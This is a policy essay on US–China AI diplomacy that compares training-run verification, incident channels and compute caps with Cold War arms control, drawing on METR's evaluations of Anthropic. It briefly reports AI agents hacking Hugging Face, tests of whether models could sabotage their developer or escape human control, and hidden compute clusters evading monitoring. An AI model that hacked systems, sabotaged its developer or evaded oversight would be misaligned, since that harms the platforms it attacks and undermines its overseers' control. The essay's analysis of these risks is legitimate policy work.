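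A training run allows more time for warning than a missile, which arrives about 30 minutes after launch. A government that learned of a 90-day run before it started would have three months to respond, so even a slow analysis might arrive in time. But Daley insists that the warning must come during the run, because inspectors who find out after someone has finished and copied the model can only learn what happened. He therefore wants continuous checks during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and escalating penalties, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to the other country's market.

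Daley admits that his proposal assumes a common interest that may not exist. Both governments have to believe that a small lead will not last, and that the harm from a sudden race to catch up would outweigh the benefit of concealment. A government that expected a permanent lead in AI would have good reason to keep its rival uninformed. In 1955 the weaker power refused to be watched, but Daley expects the leader to be the reluctant one this time. Both could be reluctant, because declarations would expose the leader's advantage and how far behind the other country is.

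### Better monitoring and better spying

Daley's main argument, about what happens after two governments agree in principle, starts from the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. To check that a training run stayed below the threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and how heavily they have been used. The answers would also show how fast the country could mobilize its computers, where the bottlenecks are, and which data centers do military work.

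How serious this problem is depends on the technology. Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos and fermenters from Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe. A silo is easy to recognize and sits apart from civilian life, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon in a plant full of unrelated commercial secrets. An AI data center is as conspicuous as a silo, but like a fermenter, it can serve customers, scientists and soldiers with the same equipment.

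Better instruments could let inspectors learn more from less access, but Daley thinks this would only partly solve the problem, because software that can detect a forbidden run in a small amount of data can also find other things there. A series of reports saying only that a laboratory is complying might reveal the timing of its experiments. Records of when chips were out of service might show how reliable the country's computers are. An analyst could combine these clues with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published papers. The inspected government also has to consider what a future AI system might extract from data its rival has stored.

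Fear of spying and demands for proof reinforce each other. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves them less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive inspection, which makes the fear of spying worse. Each improvement in AI can speed up this cycle by extracting more from inspection data and by changing what a given amount of computation can achieve.

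Daley's example of the political part comes from early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Some of the uncertainty was real, because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. But instruments could not determine whether three inspections were enough, because that depended on how much doubt each government would accept. That year's treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

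Better monitoring can make agreement harder, but it doesn't always. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors need 20 data reports a month to catch a violation reliably, and that the inspected country can safely give up to 30. New software then lets the inspectors manage with 10. If the same software lowers the safe limit to 15, the two governments can still agree on a number between 10 and 15. If it lowers the limit to 8, they can't agree. Daley shows convincingly that the second result is possible, but he has no evidence about which is more likely, and nobody has yet run such a system between hostile states.

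### Separating the proof from the secret

Daley's remedy is what he calls filterability. A filterable inspection system can separate proof of compliance from everything else inspectors might learn, and it lets the inspected country check for itself what the system collected, kept and passed on. Daley argues that a promise by the inspectors to ignore what they were not supposed to see would not be enough.

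A sealed meter in a data center could add up the computation and report once a month whether the total was within the declared limit. Twelve yes-or-no answers a year come to 12 bits of information, and a terabyte of weights is about 8 trillion bits, so nobody could steal a model through the meter. Baker and colleagues rely on the same idea when they suggest that a test should output only "pass" or "fail". A rival might still learn something from the answers, such as the month in which a laboratory began a very large run. In Daley's scheme, though, the declaration would include some of that anyway, and no filter can remove information that the agreement is meant to share.

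Under Open Skies, it would have been nearly impossible to share reassuring information while withholding sensitive information, because the photographs that reassured one side also gave it targets. The chance is better with AI, because a state might reveal the size of a training run without revealing the method that made it work. The location of the data center is harder to protect, but satellites can often find it without an agreement.

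Daley cautions that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, which falls far short of testing a whole inspection system under attack by a hostile government. He wants engineers to test what each instrument reveals when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its output with other data. No such test can cover what a country's intelligence services learn in other ways. He also wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to test claims that someone could cheat, so that opponents cannot raise a new technical objection whenever agreement is near. Expert panels would publish their conclusions and the remaining uncertainty, but not their methods.

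Starting this work before a treaty has a precedent. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing the monitoring methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast for that schedule and suggests short rounds of joint or parallel testing, which might be unofficial at first. He expects all this to slow the loop but not end it.

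### What METR could see and what it could publish

There is already some experience of letting outsiders see an AI company's secrets, although not between rival states. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was starting to get access like an employee's. The company said it could not make everything public because some information might help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would let evaluators study the evidence and publish their conclusions.

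By then, METR had spent most of an 11-week investigation on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team studied the performance of released and unreleased models, the computing used in training, staff numbers and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The team did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. METR estimated that the models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, though the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks.

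METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the conditions. Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing information. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not clearly describe some of the gaps without revealing the information that had been removed.

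Earlier reviews had needed much less removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. In a separate March review of how an Anthropic model might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) saw five passages that were missing from the public version. The autumn investigation probably needed more removed because of its subject. It examined how fast a company was improving its models, which a rival government would also want to know, and the best evidence on that is also what a competitor would most like to have.

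The private access did let METR contradict Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had much less basis for saying so. Readers still have to take METR's word for a good deal, and an American reader who thinks well of METR may accept this. The Chinese government would hardly accept an American nonprofit's summary of evidence that an American company had removed from its public report, and Washington would be no more willing to accept the equivalent from China.

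Computing is also easier to report on than safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned in September that people were talking about auditing AI companies before the science could support it, because the companies do not yet make standardized safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. An inspector can check whether a training run used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but there is no settled way to measure whether the finished model would try to escape human control.

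METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it discussed. A 90-day training run that began on that day in July would have finished in mid-October.

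## Is AI diplomacy moving from limits to visibility, and should it?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but they have not agreed to tell each other about any training run. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency", which sounds much like Open Skies. The two governments have put much less than that in writing, and they had no earlier agreement limiting AI that transparency could replace.

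### What the two governments wrote down

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe the meeting as a mismatch in their Brookings Institution article *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The 1958 conference on surprise attack had failed in much the same way. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the 2024 channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

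In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume official talks on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, a Chinese argument for cooperating while competing, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that might affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reports that Bessent made the remark about transparency after this meeting. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues.

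Xi visited Washington later that week. According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for SI incidents. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’* that, in the Chinese account, the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) confirms that both governments announced the channel.

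Neither government has publicly defined an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody knew what each side would have to tell the other. These gaps matter in cases like that of July 2026, when about 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an attack coming from American computers and wanted to know quickly whether the American government had ordered it. A working channel might have settled the matter in an hour, provided American officials knew what had happened and chose to report it.

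Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees this as the channel's main use. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote his view that it does not require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. Named contacts and an agreed way of classifying incidents would help each side establish the facts early in a crisis. But Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

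Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China's published account included one line on AI, which called for better communication, preventing security risks, and keeping AI "always under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details.

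The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement on television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the same interview. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A drone that chose its own targets during an operation a general had ordered would break the first rule but not the second. China's line on AI did not include either rule.

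The September agreement therefore resembles the hot line of 1963 more than Open Skies. A government using an incident channel learns what the other government decides to tell it, whereas Eisenhower wanted each side to see for itself.

### Was there a cap to give up?

The negotiators of 1955 had a detailed disarmament plan to turn away from, but diplomats working on AI have never had anything like it.

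The United States and China came closest to a limit on AI in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shortly before the September summit, the Asia Society still considered this their only concrete understanding on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it was not a formal agreement. The governments negotiated when and where to announce it, but each had its own reasons for keeping humans in control and would presumably have done so anyway. The statement also concerned what people may let AI decide and put no limit on how capable AI may become.

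The American government has not wanted a capability cap. According to Sedensky, Trump resisted calls to slow AI development because he thought a slowdown would help China catch up. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the new dialogue began while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. After the September summit, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that talks with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Compared with those positions, Trump's "joint guardrails" of November were a small step toward limits, at least in words. But "guardrail" can mean anything from a chatbot filter to a ban on building certain models.

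American export controls impose one real limit, on the chips that Chinese companies can buy, but China never agreed to it and the United States accepts no limit in return. Bessent told CNBC that the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, was still the best chip China could get with a license. The Commerce Department had tightened the rules again that week to cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

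These controls make the talks harder. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. A Chinese official might suspect that a list of data centers would help Washington decide which chips to block next, much as Khrushchev suspected that Open Skies would help American bombers.

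Outside government, people have argued for both visibility and limits. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (October 2026) argued for safety cooperation without a slowdown. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a slowdown on 12 September, eight days before Bessent made his proposal in New York. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the summit's agenda. Trump and Xi left with a dialogue and a channel, which is more than they had before but much less than Amodei wanted.

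### The main proposals

Proposals for what to do next differ in what they would limit and what they would reveal. MacCarthy and Schonander want only a technical exchange, in which experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare ways of testing for and reducing a short list of dangers. The list might include cyberattacks, help with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would adopt the safety measures it thought useful, whatever the other did, and neither would trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and would not seek a treaty or even shared norms.

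Such an exchange reveals methods but not results. A Chinese expert might learn how Americans check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but not how the newest American model scored. The 1955 equivalent would have been for the two air forces to compare their manuals on photo interpretation without sharing any photographs.

MacCarthy and Schonander consider two more ambitious ideas premature. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for an agreement that would constrain Chinese AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as cyberattacks and model theft. Events since July mostly support their view, because the two governments agreed on a channel but announced no red lines.

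Barnett proposes that the governments tell each other where their main AI data centers are and how capable their internal AI systems have become. This would impose no limits at first, but it would give diplomats practice before they attempted a verification agreement and help each government judge whether the other was close to building something dangerous. Barnett wants governments to have this information so that they can restrain AI later if they decide to, and argues that slowing or steering development requires largely the same monitoring as halting it.

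Barnett also helped draft an agreement that would limit AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and restrict some AI research. Countries would build up to the full agreement in stages.

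The cap is very low by current standards. Take the illustrative company used earlier, with 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at 40 per cent utilization. It would reach the limit in:

10²⁴ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours.

A 90-day training run would pass the legal limit on its first day. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would also have exceeded it.

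The draft would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 per cent utilization, 16 of them would need 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the cap. A small hidden cluster could therefore escape monitoring but could hardly exceed the cap, at least until programmers found much more efficient ways to train.

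Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead, might leak sensitive information through verification, and lacks political support. They think racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) would be worse.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, would combine complete transparency of AI research with a slowdown. The two measures depend on each other. If the leading country revealed all its methods during a race, it would soon lose its advantage, but it might accept that loss if both countries had agreed to go slowly. In the same month, Dodge and Hochberg opposed AI arms control altogether.

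The table compares the September agreement with the four proposals that would go further.

| Arrangement | What it would limit | What each side would see |
|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement of September 2026 | Nothing | Incidents that the other side reports |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Nothing | Ways of testing for a few dangers and reducing them |
| Barnett | Nothing at first | Locations of large data centers, and progress of internal systems |
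| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Chips, how their owners use them, and monitored training runs |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | The pace of development | All AI research |

The two proposals with firm limits would also reveal the most, because neither country would accept a limit it could not check. In practice, limits therefore require visibility, although governments can choose visibility alone.

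### What a rival could copy

A Soviet analyst could have used a photograph of an American airfield to plan an attack on it, but not to design a better bomber. Information about AI might help a rival build better AI, so disclosure seems riskier now than it was in 1955.

American officials already worry about copying. On 8 September 2026, according to Lim and Kok, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of someone else's model. The Chinese government called the accusation groundless.

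But a company that wants to distill a model needs many of its answers, which it can get by using the product. Knowing how many chips the model's maker owns would not help, but a description of the training method would help a lot, so the risk depends heavily on which facts a government discloses.

Even the size of a training run can reveal a technical advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American company declares a run of 10²⁶ operations, and the resulting model is as good as an earlier one that took 3 × 10²⁶. Chinese engineers would learn that somebody had found a way to train three times as efficiently, and that the method was worth looking for. The two governments could reduce this leak by reporting only that a run had crossed an agreed threshold.

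The risk of copying is therefore a serious objection to making all research transparent, and a fairly serious one to Barnett's updates on internal systems. Anthropic kept most of the best evidence of this kind out of METR's public report for that reason. The objection is weak against the technical exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose, because the exchange is meant to let each side copy the other's safety tests.

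### Which side has more to hide?

When the United States proposed Open Skies in 1955, it was ahead of the Soviet Union and already fairly open. It is also ahead in AI, but its leading companies keep their models' weights secret, while Chinese developers release almost all of theirs, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. American analysts can download and examine DeepSeek's weights, but Chinese analysts cannot do the same with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that the American government reserves for approved users in the United States.

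This makes an agreement less likely if Coe and Vaynman are right that one side having too much to hide is enough to prevent a deal. Bessent, speaking for the leader, did call for transparency, but he proposed exchanging incident reports and did not offer to open any American laboratory.

China has secrets too, though. Open weights let outsiders test what a model can do, but not find out which tests its maker ran or what the Chinese army does with its computers. Thorbecke, writing about Chinese developers, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, of which only 3.6 per cent came with a published safety report. That has begun to change. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent evaluations, and DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. But Alibaba has kept the stronger version of its latest model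 closed.

A bargain might be easier when both sides have something to hide. Eisenhower had little to offer that the Soviet government could not already find out. Today the American government would like to know more about China's military computing, and the Chinese government would like to know what unreleased American models can do. They could trade this information, although the United States, as the leader, would probably give up more.

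### Companies hold the secrets

Eisenhower could offer a blueprint of American bases because his government owned them, but Trump cannot declare a private company's training run if he doesn't know about it. Lim and Kok see the absence of private companies as a gap in the talks, and Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that companies on both sides would keep pressing for an advantage.

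Some companies already make decisions that used to belong to governments. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. It shared the model with selected organizations so they could repair their systems, a group that grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

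But governments can overrule companies. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Three days later the American government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use until the government relented. A government that can do this in three days could also require a company to declare its training runs. Letting foreigners check such declarations has a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors have visited private chemical plants since 1997.

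Private ownership is therefore more likely to delay mutual visibility than to prevent it. Barnett wants governments to start by making their own companies report their models' abilities, their incidents and their stocks of chips. Inspectors might work permanently inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear power plants. Without such rules, someone could train and release a dangerous model before any official knew it existed. The Chinese government recently announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, which might give it similar information about its own companies.

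### When one side expects to win

Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Amodei, even while asking for a slowdown, wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. People with this view have little reason to tell China how far ahead they are. If they expected a decisive lead that China could never close, they would not need an agreement on mutual warning either. Daley admits this weakness in his own proposal.

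Nobody knows whether the lead is that large. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues guessed that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Bessent believes Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. Both could be right, because Chinese companies can train good models on chips bought or rented from others. A six-month lead would become decisive only if AI sped up the leader's research much more than its rival's. METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but METR had no comparable access to a Chinese company.

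The country in the lead might also want visibility so that it can use its lead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that American officials believe China's best secret project is between 3 and 12 months behind. A cautious president who wanted to pause for safety could risk only three months. If inspections showed that the gap was nine months, the pause could last three times as long.

The same inspections could do harm. If they showed a one-month gap, the president might cancel the pause and tell the companies to hurry. If Chinese officials learned that they were nine months behind, they might try to close the gap by theft or sabotage.

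### A danger inside a declared run

Eisenhower wanted to know what another government might be preparing to do. If Soviet bombers stayed on their runways, Americans were safe from them. But an AI system might escape its developer's control even if the developer had declared the training run, let inspectors in and planned no harm.

Both governments take the possibility seriously, at least on paper. In September 2026 Chinese officials added loss of control to the risks in their national framework for AI safety. Thorbecke also reports that a Shanghai laboratory tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic elements of losing control were already present and measurable.

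Visibility might still make such an accident less likely by slowing the race. In the September column, Thorbecke argues that each side needs to see what the other fears and how it is responding, so that suspicion does not become an excuse for recklessness. That is plausible, but the same column suggests that American companies feel the most pressure from one another. If OpenAI were mainly worried about Anthropic, it would have as much reason to hurry after an agreement with China as before.

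The technical exchange has an advantage that inspection lacks. If American researchers found a reliable way to keep an AI system under control and shared it with China, Chinese systems would become safer too, which would make Americans safer. It would make sense to share such a method even with an enemy, provided it did not also make the enemy's AI more powerful.

The case for going further than visibility depends on how large the danger is, and much of the disagreement over AI diplomacy is about that. Scher and colleagues point out that many experts see around a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction, and conclude that governments must stop the most advanced training until somebody knows how to make it safe. For anyone who accepts that figure, visibility is mostly a way to check that the other side has stopped too. Someone who thinks the danger is a thousand times smaller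 may reasonably be content with a warning system.

### Preparing limits or replacing them

Khrushchev complained that Open Skies would let armaments keep growing, and a dialogue on AI could have a similar effect. Officials could meet twice a year to exchange views and cite the meetings whenever anyone asked about limits. Kratsios's warning against global governance suggests some in Washington would be happy with this. MacCarthy and Schonander are more open to limits than their short-term advice suggests, since they think red lines and restrictions on releasing models might follow once the two sides trust each other a little more.

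Satellites and growing Soviet strength eventually helped bring about limits on missiles. But almost 16 years passed between the first U-2 flight over the Soviet Union and the SALT I agreements, and diplomats working on AI may not have that long.

They also cannot count on undoing what happens in the meantime. A government can destroy excess missiles while its rival watches, but nobody can prove that every copy of an AI model is gone. Barnett points out that ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips. If the two countries agreed on a cap after one had trained a dangerous model, they would have to watch every computer that could run it.

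What the two sides reveal can help show whether visibility is laying the basis for limits. To enforce a cap on training, they would need to know how many chips there are, where they are and what their owners do with them. Barnett's exchange would supply the locations of the main data centers. The incident channel supplies none of this information, so even ten years of perfect operation might not make either government better able to check a cap.

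The technical exchange could help the two countries agree on limits later. If they one day wanted to ban the release of models that can help someone make a pathogen, they would first have to agree on how to test for that ability. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the exchange to lead to a treaty any time soon, but if it produced tests that both sides trusted, it would solve one of the harder problems in writing one.

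More visibility therefore seems worth having, as long as governments do not mistake it for safety. They could sensibly start by disclosing the locations of large data centers, because satellites can often find the buildings anyway and the locations would give a rival little to copy. Reports on the abilities of unreleased models would be more informative but much harder to get, so they could wait. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the two presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could at least agree there on what counts as an incident.
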